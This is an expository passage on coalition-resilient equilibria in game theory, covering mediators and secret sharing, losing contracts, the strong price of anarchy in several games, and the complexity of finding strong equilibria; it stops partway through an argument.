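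Halpern's shorter summary requires only that an outcome be both k-resilient and t-immune, which is weaker. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium and 1-immune, since a lone deviation changes nobody's payoff. It is not (1,1)-robust, because if one player switches to B, the other gains by switching too.

Brenguier relaxes immunity by letting deviators lower the others' payoffs by up to $r$. The profile in which everyone stays at the bargaining table meets this condition only if $r$ is at least 2.

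### What a mediator adds

Most games have no (k,t)-robust equilibrium beyond the Nash case, but some have one when the players can use a mediator, a third party they all trust. Halpern's example is Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in distributed computing. A general wants either to attack or to retreat, and up to $t$ of the $n$ soldiers, possibly including the general, are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all make the same decision, and if the general is loyal, that decision must match his preference. This is easy with a mediator, because the general tells the mediator his preference and the mediator passes it on to everyone.

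A mediator can also correlate the players' actions by drawing lots. Players may have no one they all trust, so game theorists and cryptographers have asked when players can get the same result by talking among themselves. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. A conversation implements a mediator's equilibrium if it is an equilibrium of the required kind and leads to the same actions with the same probabilities, whatever the players' private information.

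Abraham and colleagues worked out how many players this takes. The last three columns of the table give the smallest number for particular values of $k$ and $t$.

| Number of players | Result | Further requirements | k=1, t=0 | k=1, t=1 | k=2, t=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | exact, within a fixed time | none | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| n > 2k + 3t | exact, but with no fixed time limit | a punishment and known payoffs | 3 | 6 | 8 |
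| n > 2k + 2t | within ε | a way to broadcast | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| n > k + 3t | within ε | cryptography | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| n > k + t | within ε | cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 4 |

"Within ε" means that a coalition may gain, but its members cannot all gain more than a small amount ε. A broadcast is a message that every player receives in the same form. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted directory that lets players check one another's digital signatures.

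In the first row, the same conversation works for any payoffs under which the mediator's version is an equilibrium, so players don't need to know each other's payoffs. In the last two rows, the expected length of the conversation can depend on the payoffs, and without a punishment it can also depend on ε.

The first four thresholds are exact in the sense that Abraham and colleagues construct a game below each one in which the method fails. The method may still work in other games with as few players. Several of these proofs rely on the fact that ordinary messages cannot guarantee Byzantine agreement when a third or more of the participants are traitors.

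A punishment is a strategy the other players can use to push any $k+t$ players below their equilibrium payoffs. It lowers the coefficient of $k$ from 3 to 2 because members of a coalition fear detection. The coefficient of $t$ stays at 3 because players with unknown aims may not care about being detected.

Immunity also limits the use of punishments. If $n \le k + 2t$, no effective punishment can exist. Suppose $t$ players start punishing for no reason. At most $k+t$ players remain, so an effective punishment would have to harm them, which immunity rules out. (Abraham and colleagues print the condition as $n \le 2k + t$, but their argument needs $n \le k + 2t$.) Brenguier raises a related objection to Nash equilibria that depend on punishment, since a single faulty device can set off a response that blocks the whole system.

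### Replacing the mediator with secret sharing

The main tool for replacing a mediator is Adi Shamir's scheme for dividing a secret among $n$ people so that any $m$ of them can recover it. The owner picks a random polynomial $f$ of degree $m-1$ with $f(0)$ equal to the secret, and gives person $i$ the value $f(i)$. For $m = 2$ the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 5 and the line is $5 + 2x$, three people receive 7, 9 and 11. Any two of them can work out the line and find its value at 0, which is 5. One person alone learns nothing if the arithmetic is done modulo a prime such as 13, because each possible secret fits her share equally well.

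*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* describes how $n > 3k$ players can use such shares to do the mediator's work:

1. Each player divides her private information and a random number into shares and gives one share of each to every player. It takes $k+1$ shares to recover anything.
2. The players compute with the shares. Each ends up with one share of every player's recommended action, and nobody sees the inputs. The sum of the random numbers replaces the mediator's lottery, and a coalition cannot bias it as long as one other player picks her number at random.
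3. Each player sends every other player the share of that player's own action.
4. Each player waits for $2k+1$ shares that agree with one another and reconstructs her action.

Because $n > 3k$, at least $2k+1$ honest players send a share. At most $k$ of any $2k+1$ shares can be false, so at least $k+1$ are genuine, enough to determine the right action.

### Why players may keep their shares

Cryptographers usually assume that honest participants will pool their shares when asked. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, instead assume that each player wants first to learn the secret and second to have as few others as possible learn it. If all players are supposed to reveal their shares simultaneously, a player never does worse by withholding hers. She does better when exactly $m-1$ others reveal theirs, because she learns the secret and they do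 not.

With two players who need both shares, this is exactly the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as learning the secret alone, both learning it, neither learning it, and only the other learning it. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) also describes the general problem as a form of Prisoner's Dilemma, and illustrates it with heirs who hold shares of the location of a pot of gold.

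When $m$ is less than $n$, everyone revealing their share is still a Nash equilibrium, because one missing share makes no difference. It withstands coalitions of up to $n - m$ players but no larger ones. For example, with three players and $m = 2$, two players can withhold their shares and each combine their own with the third player's, while she has only her own.

Halpern and Teague prove that a protocol with a known time limit cannot solve the problem if players rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Nobody has a reason to reveal anything in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. They also give a randomised protocol that solves the problem in a constant number of rounds on average.

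A simplified version for two players shows why randomness helps. Suppose an issuer hands out new shares in each round, which contain the real secret with probability $\beta$ and a recognisable dummy otherwise. Players can tell which only by combining their shares, and if one player fails to reveal hers, the other stops for good. Suppose also that a player gets 2 if she alone learns the secret, 1 if both learn it, and 0 if neither does. A player who cheats expects $2\beta$, compared with 1 if she is honest, so she does better by being honest if $\beta$ is below ½. At $\beta = ⅓$, the process takes three rounds on average. If learning the secret alone were worth 10, $\beta$ would have to be below 1/10 and the process would take more than ten rounds on average. Abraham and colleagues prove that two players can't avoid this kind of dependence on payoffs.

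### Why three players need an open-ended conversation

Abraham and colleagues strengthen the result on time limits. They show that in some three-player games, no bounded conversation that reproduces the mediator's result is even a Nash equilibrium, although a punishment is available.

Their example has three players with shares of a secret bit. Each must name the bit. If all are right, each gets 1. Otherwise, a player who is right gets 2 and one who is wrong gets −3. With a mediator who collects the shares and announces the bit, telling the truth is an equilibrium. Without one, the argument runs as follows:

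1. If the conversation always ends by a fixed round, there is a last round in which some player, say player 1, may still be learning the bit. Before that round, what she has heard is compatible with both 0 and 1.
2. From that round on, player 3 can send the messages that she would have sent if the bit had been the other value, while player 2 continues honestly.
3. Player 1 cannot distinguish this from the case in which player 3 is honest and player 2 is lying. She can't be right in both cases, so at least one of the other two has a lie that sometimes misleads her.
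4. Lying costs that player nothing, because the messages she receives in the same round tell her the bit. She gets 2 when the lie works and at least 1 otherwise.

The liar already knows the secret by the time anyone could punish her. In an open-ended conversation, she can't be sure she will learn it before she can be punished, so the threat still deters her. The result also shows that a bounded three-player protocol Elchanan Ben-Porath published in 2003 cannot be correct.

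### What the players still have to trust

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that, without a mediator, players must still trust private channels and, when there are few players, the public-key infrastructure. They argue that people on the internet, where alliances shift constantly, may find these easier to trust than a mediator.

Cryptography also causes a problem for the definition of equilibrium. A player can always try to guess a key, and if the attempt is free, even a tiny chance of success makes it worthwhile. Honest play is then not a Nash equilibrium. It may not even be one to within ε, since the prize could be enormous. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, propose comparing average payoffs over $m$ independent plays instead of expected payoffs. A deviation counts only if

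$$\Pr[\bar U' \ge \bar U] - \Pr[\bar U \ge \bar U'] > \varepsilon,$$

where $\bar U'$ is the average from deviating and $\bar U$ the average from not deviating.

Suppose honest play always gives the same payoff, and an attack succeeds with probability $2^{-100}$ but gains $2^{110}$ when it does. The expected gain is 1,024. But even in a million plays, the chance of a single success is less than one in $10^{24}$, so the attack does not count. One objection is that a player who maximises her expected payoff would still attempt it.

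Psomas and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with unbreakable cryptography remains a pseudo-Nash equilibrium with real cryptography if the cryptography's security depends on facts about the world, such as the difficulty of a computation. They exclude protocols that are secure only if most participants are honest, because the equilibrium is supposed to establish whether players will be honest.

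### Credible threats and honest mistakes

Another difficulty in games played over time is that carrying out a punishment may hurt the punisher. If A threatens to destroy the world unless B pays her a dollar, B paying is a Nash equilibrium, but A probably wouldn't carry out the threat. Sequential equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring every player's strategy to be her best choice at every point of the game, given her beliefs, including at points that the equilibrium never reaches.

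*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* extends this to coalitions that pool their information. Its main result is that $n$ players can replace a mediator and keep a k-resilient sequential equilibrium if $n > 3k$. This holds for both the k-strong and the strict sense of "resilient". For $k = 1$, four players are enough, whereas Dino Gerardi's 2004 result needed five.

If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, the condition becomes $n > 4k$. A player who has sent nothing then looks the same as one whose message is late, so the others cannot wait for more than $n - k$ players. Roughly speaking, those $n - k$ players must still number more than $3k$. Both thresholds are the lowest possible, but neither result allows for faulty players in addition to the coalition.

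The hard part of the proof concerns what players believe after something has gone wrong. Suppose four players each pick a number from 1 to 4. Everyone gets 0 if they pick at least three different numbers and 1 otherwise. A mediator who assigns a different number to each player creates an equilibrium, because if one player switches, at least three different numbers remain and everyone still gets 0. Suppose instead that the players replace the mediator by talking to each other, and one of them receives a message that makes no sense. If she suspects that two others have the same number, she may want to copy it, because everyone would then get 1.

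The proof avoids this by giving every coalition "k-paranoid" beliefs. Its members assume that anyone who sent a wrong message sent it only to them, and that the other players are still being honest with one another, so they see no point in deviating. The definition of sequential equilibrium permits these beliefs, but a player who receives a garbled message might more naturally suspect that the whole system has failed.

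### Contracts signed before play

Players who can sign binding contracts have another way to deter deviations. In the "losing contracts" that Fligler proposed in April 2026, each player agrees to give up part of her own payoff if she defects, and nobody else receives it. In the two-suspect story, the suspects might agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. A suspect who confesses alone then serves six years instead of none, which is worse than the one year she would serve if both stayed silent.

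The penalty for player $i$ is slightly more than the most she could ever gain by defecting:

$$r_i = \max_{a_{-i}}\big[u_i(D, a_{-i}) - u_i(C, a_{-i})\big] + \varepsilon,$$

where C is cooperation, D is defection, and Fligler sets $\varepsilon$ to 1. If there are several levels of cooperation, the formula adds up the largest gain from each step down.

Fligler defines an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma as a game in which any two players face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma once the other players' choices are fixed. In one of his three-player examples, defecting always gains a player exactly 1, so each penalty is 2.

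| Who defects | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 |
| player 1 | 8, 5, 3 | 6, 5, 3 |
| player 2 | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 6, 4 |
| player 3 | 5, 5, 8 | 5, 5, 6 |
| players 1 and 2 | 5, 6, 1 | 3, 4, 1 |
| players 1 and 3 | 6, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| players 2 and 3 | 2, 6, 5 | 2, 4, 3 |
| everyone | 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |

Fligler proves that joint cooperation becomes the only Nash equilibrium and that no coalition can raise its total payoff by leaving it, which makes it sum-strong. A shorter argument gives an even stronger result:

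1. With the penalty, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the others do.
2. In this kind of dilemma, a player always gains when somebody else starts to cooperate.
3. So each player gets her highest possible payoff when everyone cooperates, and no coalition can give even one member more. Joint cooperation is strictly k-resilient for every $k$.

Step 2 is essential. Fligler describes another game in which three players get 8 each if they all cooperate, but if one defects, the other two get 10 each. The penalties again make cooperation the only Nash equilibrium, but two players who defect together get 9 each instead of 8.

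A penalty may not deter defection if it is paid to other players instead of being destroyed. Suppose that in the game in the table, two defectors pay their penalties to each other, and three defectors each pay the next in a circle. If everyone defects, each player pays 2 and receives 2, so universal defection remains an equilibrium. A coalition can also return part of the penalty to the defector. In a variant of the game, player 1 gets 16 by defecting alone and has to pay 10 of it to player 2, who would otherwise have 5. If player 2 returns 2, they end up with 8 and 13, while cooperation would have given them 7 each.

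### Objections to losing contracts

The contract needs an outside enforcer who can see who defected and either collect the penalty or make sure nobody keeps it. Fligler recognises that a contract with payments between players requires less. He suggests treating the penalty as a debt if a player cannot pay.

A harder problem is that nobody benefits from a penalty once a player has defected. If player 1 defects in the three-player game, enforcing the penalty leaves the players with payoffs of 6, 5 and 3. She could instead offer the other two 0.4 each to cancel it, which would leave the three with 7.2, 5.4 and 3.4. All three prefer this, and player 1 gets more than the 7 she would have got by cooperating. The contract therefore works only if the enforcer refuses to cancel a penalty even when every signatory asks.

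Players may also prefer not to sign. If only players 1 and 2 sign, they will cooperate while player 3 defects and gets 8 instead of 7. To prevent this, Fligler proposes a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. He calls signing "strictly dominant" in that case, but in the usual sense it is only weakly dominant, since a signature makes no difference when another player refuses. The clause also lets a single faulty or hostile player return everyone to mutual defection.

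Even a contract that everyone has signed does not provide immunity. If player 1 defects by mistake, she pays the penalty, but player 3's payoff still falls from 7 to 3.

Fligler extends the construction to some public goods games, in which players contribute to a common fund that is multiplied by $a$ and shared equally. His definition requires $a$ to be more than half the number of players, since otherwise two players would lose by contributing together. This excludes many ordinary cases, such as ten players with a multiplier of 3. But the three-step argument works whenever each contribution helps the others. If each of the ten can contribute one unit or nothing, full contribution gives everyone 3, and a player gains 0.7 by keeping the unit. A penalty of 1 therefore makes full contribution strictly resilient to coalitions of every size.

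## What resilience to larger groups gains and costs

In a public goods game with suitable penalties, the outcome that resists every coalition also has the largest total payoff. In other games, an outcome that no group wants to leave may be bad for the players as a whole, and some group may want to leave the outcome with the largest total payoff.

The usual measure of how bad equilibria can be is the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed in 1999. It is the largest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff of the worst Nash equilibrium. With costs instead of payoffs the ratio is turned over, so it is never below 1. Andelman and colleagues extended the idea to coalitions. If $U(a)$ is the total payoff of outcome $a$ and $E_k$ is the set of k-strong equilibria, the k-strong price of anarchy is

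$$\mathrm{PoA}_k = \frac{\max_a U(a)}{\min_{a \in E_k} U(a)}.$$

The $k$-strong price of anarchy is the ordinary price of anarchy at $k = 1$ and the strong price of anarchy at $k = n$. Players can end up in a bad Nash equilibrium because they are selfish or because they cannot coordinate. Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, argue that the strong price of anarchy excludes the loss from poor coordination and leaves only the loss from selfishness.

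Raising $k$ can remove outcomes from $E_k$ but never adds any, so the worst remaining equilibrium gets better or stays the same, while the best gets worse or stays the same. The price of stability measures the second effect because it uses the best equilibrium where the price of anarchy uses the worst. If $E_k$ becomes empty, neither ratio is defined. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, the price of anarchy is 1.2/0.4 = 3 at $k = 1$, but at $k = 2$ there is no equilibrium left to compare with the optimum.

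### Coordination games on graphs

The ordinary price of anarchy of a coordination game can be infinite. Suppose each player can choose either a private colour, which nobody else has, or a colour available to all. If everyone chooses their private colour, no neighbours match, and no player can create a match by switching alone. The total payoff is 0, although all neighbours would match if every player chose the common colour.

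Two neighbours who can switch together would leave this equilibrium at once. For $k$ from 2 to $n$, Apt and colleagues prove that the worst ratio among games with a k-strong equilibrium satisfies

$$2\,\frac{n-1}{k-1} - 1 \;\le\; \mathrm{PoA}_k \;\le\; 2\,\frac{n-1}{k-1}.$$

With 11 players, the bounds are as follows.

| Coalition size k | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 20 |
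| 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 |

The upper bound follows from comparing a k-strong equilibrium $s$ with an optimal outcome $\sigma$. Slightly shortened, the argument is:

1. Take any $k$ players and suppose they all switch to their colours in $\sigma$. At least one of them does not gain. Her payoff in $s$ is therefore at least the number of group members she matches in $\sigma$.
2. Remove her and repeat the argument with the other $k-1$ players, then with $k-2$, and so on. This counts each link inside the group that succeeds in $\sigma$ exactly once, so the group's total payoff in $s$ is at least the number of such links.
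3. Add up these inequalities over all groups of $k$ players. Each player belongs to $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ groups, and each link lies inside $\binom{n-2}{k-2}$ of them.
4. The total payoff in $\sigma$ is twice its number of successful links, so the ratio is at most $2\binom{n-1}{k-1}/\binom{n-2}{k-2} = 2(n-1)/(k-1)$.

The lower bound at $k = 2$ comes from a game with two hubs, linked to each other and to the same nine other players, who have no links among themselves. The hubs can choose red or green, and the others blue or green. If everyone chooses green, all 19 links succeed and the total payoff is 38. If the hubs choose red and the others blue, only the link between the hubs succeeds and the total is 2, so the ratio between the two totals is 19. No pair can improve on the second outcome, because a hub who switches to green with one partner still has only one match.

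At $k = 11$ the upper bound of 2 is exact. Suppose players 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a ring in that order, and player 4 can choose only red while the others can choose red or blue. If everyone chooses red, the total is 8. If the first three choose blue, the total is 4. Player 2 then already matches both her neighbours, so she won't join a deviation, and without her players 1 and 3 cannot match more than one neighbour each. Adding seven players with no links brings the number of players to 11 and leaves the ratio at 2.

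These improvements apply only when a $k$-strong equilibrium exists, and existence is guaranteed in every coordination game only for $k$ up to 2. With 11 players, the bound of 20 therefore covers every game, but the bound of 2 covers only games that have a strong equilibrium. The best 2-strong equilibrium is always optimal, because an outcome that maximizes the number of successful links is 2-strong.

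Removing players one at a time also works for many games that don't involve graphs. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, prove that the strong price of anarchy is at most 2 in any game where welfare never falls when another player takes part and each player gets at least what her participation adds to welfare. The proof starts with a coalition of everyone and repeatedly removes a member who would not gain if the remaining coalition switched to the optimum. The removed players' equilibrium payoffs then add up to at least the optimal welfare minus the equilibrium welfare. If payoffs never add up to more than welfare, the optimal welfare is at most twice the equilibrium welfare.

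### Jobs on machines

In job scheduling, Andelman and colleagues measure social cost as the highest load on any machine instead of the players' total cost. They focus on unrelated machines, where a job's processing time can depend on the machine in any way.

Suppose three jobs each have their own machine, where they take 0.01, and take 1 on either of the others. If each job runs on the next job's machine, every load is 1. A job that moves to its own machine alone shares it with another job, for a load of 1.01. Two jobs cannot both gain by moving, because each gains only by having its own machine to itself, and the third job occupies one of those machines. If all three move to their own machines, every load falls to 0.01. The ratio of the equilibrium load to the optimal load is therefore 100 for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, and reducing the 0.01 makes it arbitrarily large. With $m$ machines, the price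 of anarchy is unbounded for every $k$ below $m$.

For larger coalitions, Andelman and colleagues found an upper bound of order $nm^2/k$ for $n$ jobs. Fiat and colleagues narrowed the range to

$$\frac{(m-1)(n-m+1)}{k-m+1} \;\le\; \mathrm{PoA}_k \;\le\; \frac{2m(n-m+1)}{k-m+2}.$$

With three machines and 12 jobs, this gives 20 to 30 at $k = 3$ and 5 to 12 at $k = 6$. When all the jobs can deviate together, the worst ratio is exactly $m$, here 3, however many jobs there are. The proof of that upper bound is short:

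1. The lowest load is at most the optimal highest load, which we can call OPT. Otherwise all the jobs would gain by moving to the optimal schedule.
2. Sort the machines by load. If one machine's load exceeded the next one's by more than OPT, all the jobs on that machine and on any with higher loads could move to their optimal machines and gain.
3. The highest load is therefore at most $m$ times OPT.

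Resilience to larger coalitions does not always lower the price of anarchy. On identical machines, both the ordinary and the strong price of anarchy are $2m/(m+1)$. For example, with three machines and six jobs, three of length 3 and three of length 1, the best schedule puts one job of each length on every machine, for loads of 4. Another schedule has loads of 3, 6 and 3, with two long jobs on the second machine and all the short jobs on the third. A long job could gain only by moving to the third machine after a short job left it, and a short job would leave only if both long jobs left the second machine. Both long jobs would then be on the third machine, so neither would gain. This schedule is therefore a strong equilibrium, and its highest load is 1.5 times the optimum.

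The ratio can also fall abruptly. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) studies charging over $T$ time steps and finds that the k-strong price of anarchy is infinite for every $k$ up to $T-2$, but at most $T$ at $k = T-1$ if prices ascend. With 24 steps, resistance to coalitions of up to 22 players puts no bound on the welfare loss, but extending it to coalitions of 23 limits the loss to a factor of 24 under ascending prices.

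### Network creation

In the network creation game, where players buy links at a price $\alpha$ and pay for distances, Andelman and colleagues prove that the strong price of anarchy is at most 2 for every $\alpha \ge 2$:

1. Suppose every player who buys a link has a total distance above $3n-5$ to the others. The buyers could all link to one common player and share out the links to everyone else so that no buyer pays for more links than before. Each buyer's total distance would then be at most $3n-5$, so they would all gain.
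2. In a strong equilibrium, some buyer therefore has a total distance of at most $3n-5$.
3. In any Nash equilibrium, the total cost is at most $(n-1)(2\alpha + n - 1 + D)$, where $D$ is any one player's total distance. Step 2 reduces this to $2(n-1)(\alpha + 2n - 3)$.
4. The cheapest network is a star, which costs $(n-1)(\alpha + 2n - 2)$, more than half as much.

The exact value is still unknown. Janus and de Keijzer found strong equilibria whose cost approaches 1.5 times the optimum. When each link costs $2n$, their networks have as many links as a star, but most pairs of players are four links apart instead of two. Links cost about $2n^2$ in both, while distances add about $4n^2$ in theirs and $2n^2$ in the star.

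For ordinary Nash equilibria, nobody has proved a constant upper bound on cost relative to the optimum that holds at every price. Some of these equilibria cost close to three times the optimum, so requiring resilience to coalitions does improve the worst case. The table compares the known upper bounds, where "constant" means a bound that does not depend on the number of players and $\varepsilon$ is any fixed positive number.

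| Link price α | Nash equilibria | Strong equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| from 2 to $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ | constant | 2 |
| from $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ to $(1+\varepsilon)n$ | $2^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ | 2 |
| above $(1+\varepsilon)n$ | constant | 2 |

The middle bound grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. When the price is at least $2n$, every Nash equilibrium is a tree, and *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (2023) restates the known result that an equilibrium tree costs at most five times as much as a star.

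*The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) lists the middle range as the main open problem. It settles the question for a variant in which a player pays for her distance to the farthest player instead of the sum of her distances. In this variant, the price of anarchy has no constant bound when the link price is 1. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the family of networks that proves this, and Schlegel verified it. The networks' cost relative to a star grows very slowly with the number of players. The smallest network has 59,280 players and costs about 3.3 times as much as a star, and the next has about 120 million players and costs 6 times as much.

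These equilibria are not resilient to a coalition of all players, because each player's cost is at least 8 in the smallest network and would be at most 3 in a star. Any strong equilibrium at this price must have a player whose cost is at most 3 and who is therefore within three links of everyone. Together with a bound that Schlegel uses for all Nash equilibria, this implies that a strong equilibrium costs at most four times the optimum.

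Such arguments let the whole population redesign the network at once. *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* (2009) objects that this makes strong equilibrium "extremely restrictive" and effectively forces nearly optimal outcomes. The objection seems fair for large networks, because nobody could organise such a coalition. Andelman and colleagues left open what smaller coalitions achieve in their game. *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation* (2022) has an encouraging result for a related game, in which both players must agree to a link and pay for it. It finds that, among tree networks, resistance to coalitions of three is enough for a constant price of anarchy.

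### When resilience lowers welfare

Society does not always benefit when its outcomes resist larger groups, even if the price of anarchy falls. One example is Halpern's 0/1 game, in which any two players can raise their payoffs from 1 to 2 by leaving the others with nothing. The table gives the total payoffs of the best and worst pure equilibria with 100 players.

| Coalition size k | Best survivor | Worst survivor |
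|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 to 99 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |

If pairs can deviate together, the best outcome, in which everyone picks 0, is no longer an equilibrium. The worst outcome, in which everyone picks 1, remains an equilibrium until all 100 players can switch to 0 together. The price of anarchy then falls from infinity to 25, but the only equilibria left are those in which two players take everything, and the best of these is 25 times worse than the best equilibrium without coalitions.

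This happens because a coalition ignores how much its deviation harms outsiders. Even when the total does not fall, as in Gogoi's graph, the coalition gains only at the outsiders' expense. In the traffic simulations of Psarou and colleagues, the autonomous vehicles were slower on average in a strong equilibrium than in the Nash equilibrium that the coalition had left. Andelman and colleagues themselves warn that more coordination can reduce efficiency. They cite work showing that when groups are fixed in advance and each maximises its members' total payoff, collusion can make the outcome worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

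When players have no conflicting interests, an equilibrium that is resilient to every coalition also maximises welfare. In *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), every agent tries to maximise the welfare of the whole system. A coalition of all $n$ agents would deviate from any outcome with less than maximum welfare, so the strong price of anarchy is 1. For coalitions of intermediate size, a linear program gives the exact worst-case ratio.

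A low ratio is also no use in a game that has no equilibrium of the required kind. In network creation with a link price between 1 and 2, the worst Nash equilibrium is a star, which costs less than 4/3 as much as the cheapest network. The star can withstand coalitions of two, but with six or more players no network withstands coalitions of three. Requiring that resilience therefore rules out every network, although the Nash equilibria were already close to optimal. Liu and colleagues avoid empty sets by looking for an outcome that minimises the largest average gain of any coalition, a quantity that always has a value.

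## Computing equilibria and minimising what coalitions can gain

A strong equilibrium may not exist, and even when one does, in many games it is much harder to find than a Nash equilibrium. Both are reasons to settle for an outcome that coalitions can improve on only slightly.

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. They call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. The table describes the relevant classes of problem.

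| Class | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| P | problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves |
| NP | yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check |
| co-NP | yes-or-no questions where every "no" has such a proof |
| Σ₂ᵖ | questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes this quick check?" |
| ∃R | questions that amount to whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers |
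| PPAD | searches for something that must exist, such as a Nash equilibrium, because a certain kind of path must have an end |

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and nobody has proved that none exists.

### Counting the deviations

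The direct way to check an outcome is to go through every coalition and every joint deviation. If $n$ players have $m$ actions each, the number of deviations by at most $k$ players is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{n}{j} (m-1)^j,$$

since a coalition of $j$ players has $(m-1)^j$ ways for all its members to change their actions. With 100 players the numbers are as follows.

| Largest coalition k | Two actions each | Three actions each |
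|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 79 million | 2.5 billion |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

For any fixed $k$ the count grows roughly like $n^k$, so a computer can check pairs or triples even in large games. At $k = n$ it equals $m^n - 1$, the number of outcomes other than the current one.

Probably no method can avoid the enumeration in general. Apt and colleagues prove that in coordination games on graphs, deciding whether a given outcome is k-strong is co-NP-complete when $k$ is part of the input. One coalition and its deviation are enough to prove that an outcome is not k-strong, but proving that it is k-strong requires ruling out all such deviations. If, for each colour, the players who can choose it form a forest, the check takes polynomial time. Apt and colleagues also compute strong equilibria in polynomial time on such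 graphs, and on two of the other kinds for which they prove that strong equilibria exist.

### Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists

The difficulty of this question depends on how the input describes the game. A full payoff table lists all $m^n$ outcomes, so if no player randomises, an algorithm can answer the question in time polynomial in the table's length by comparing every pair of outcomes.

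Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is hard even with few players if they can randomise. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2008 that the problem is NP-complete for two-player symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and interchangeable payoffs. Marie Louisa Tølbøll Berthelsen and Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen proved in 2022 that it is ∃R-complete for three players. One reason for the difference is that a player's expected payoff from an action is linear in a single opponent's probabilities, but with two opponents it contains products of their probabilities.

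Finding a strong equilibrium in a two-player game can be hard, but Kapron and Samieefar cite work showing that it takes polynomial time on average once each payoff has undergone a small random change. This fits the straight-line theorem of Braggion and colleagues, because almost any such change destroys the strong equilibria in which a player randomises, so only the pure outcomes need checking.

A full payoff table is too large to write out when there are many players, so researchers use games with short descriptions. In congestion games, for example, the input lists only the facilities' costs and the players' options. Hoefer and Skopalik prove in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria* that deciding whether a congestion game has a strong equilibrium is co-NP-hard. This holds even when all players have the same start and destination in a network so simple that a Nash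 equilibrium is easy to compute. With two players the problem is still NP-hard, but only weakly, meaning that the hard cases need very large costs. The two-player result extends to k-strong equilibria for every $k \ge 2$.

Checking whether an outcome is a strong equilibrium can be easy even when deciding whether one exists is hard. In an anonymous game, a player's cost depends on how many players choose each action and not on who they are. With 100 players and three actions, there are $3^{100}$ outcomes but only 5,151 ways to divide the players by number. For each division, Hoefer and Skopalik try to match every player with a place, where a player can either keep her action or take a place that lowers her cost. A complete matching in which somebody moves is a profitable joint deviation.

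Deciding whether an anonymous game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, even with a small fixed number of actions. The proof turns a logical formula into a game where some players choose truth values for the formula's variables. If those values violate part of the formula, a coalition gains by switching to a special action. Once anyone uses that action, two other players face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Since the dilemma has no strong equilibrium, the game has one only if some choice of values satisfies the formula. In graphical games, where each player's payoff can depend in any way on the player's neighbours, the existence problem is complete for the larger class Σ₂ᵖ.

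Hoefer and Skopalik give a fast algorithm for games in which each player picks one facility and costs never fall as more players use a facility, even if the costs differ from player to player. The algorithm starts from a Nash equilibrium, where a coalition can gain only by trading places, by the argument for identical players. It therefore keeps the number of users at each facility fixed and finds the reassignment with the lowest total cost in which every player who moves gains. No coalition can improve on the result.

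Kapron and Samieefar study approximate versions of k-strong, strictly k-resilient and coalition-proof equilibrium for a fixed coalition size. They state that finding one is PPAD-complete if payoffs are concave in the joint strategies of every group of players. For the first two notions, this needs a further condition, because a PPAD problem always has a solution and these equilibria may not exist even when payoffs are jointly concave. Suppose two players choose efforts between 0 and 1, with payoffs $u_1 = x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1$ and $u_2 = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$. These payoffs are linear, and therefore jointly concave. Each player acting alone does best by choosing 0, but if both switch from 0 to 1, each gains ½. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a continuum of actions, and it has no 2-strong equilibrium, not even an approximate one with small error.

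### Limiting gains to a factor

One way to relax the strong condition is to ignore small improvements. In an $\alpha$-approximate $k$-equilibrium, no coalition of at most $k$ players can deviate so that each member gets more than $\alpha$ times her current payoff. When $\alpha = 1$, this is a $k$-strong equilibrium.

Mona Rahn and Guido Schäfer, whose 2015 work Liu and colleagues summarise, found that such equilibria exist in coordination games on graphs when $\alpha$ is at least 2. A short argument uses the earlier formula for joint deviations, $\Delta W = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta u_i - \Delta W_S$, where $W$ is the number of successful links and $W_S$ the number inside the coalition:

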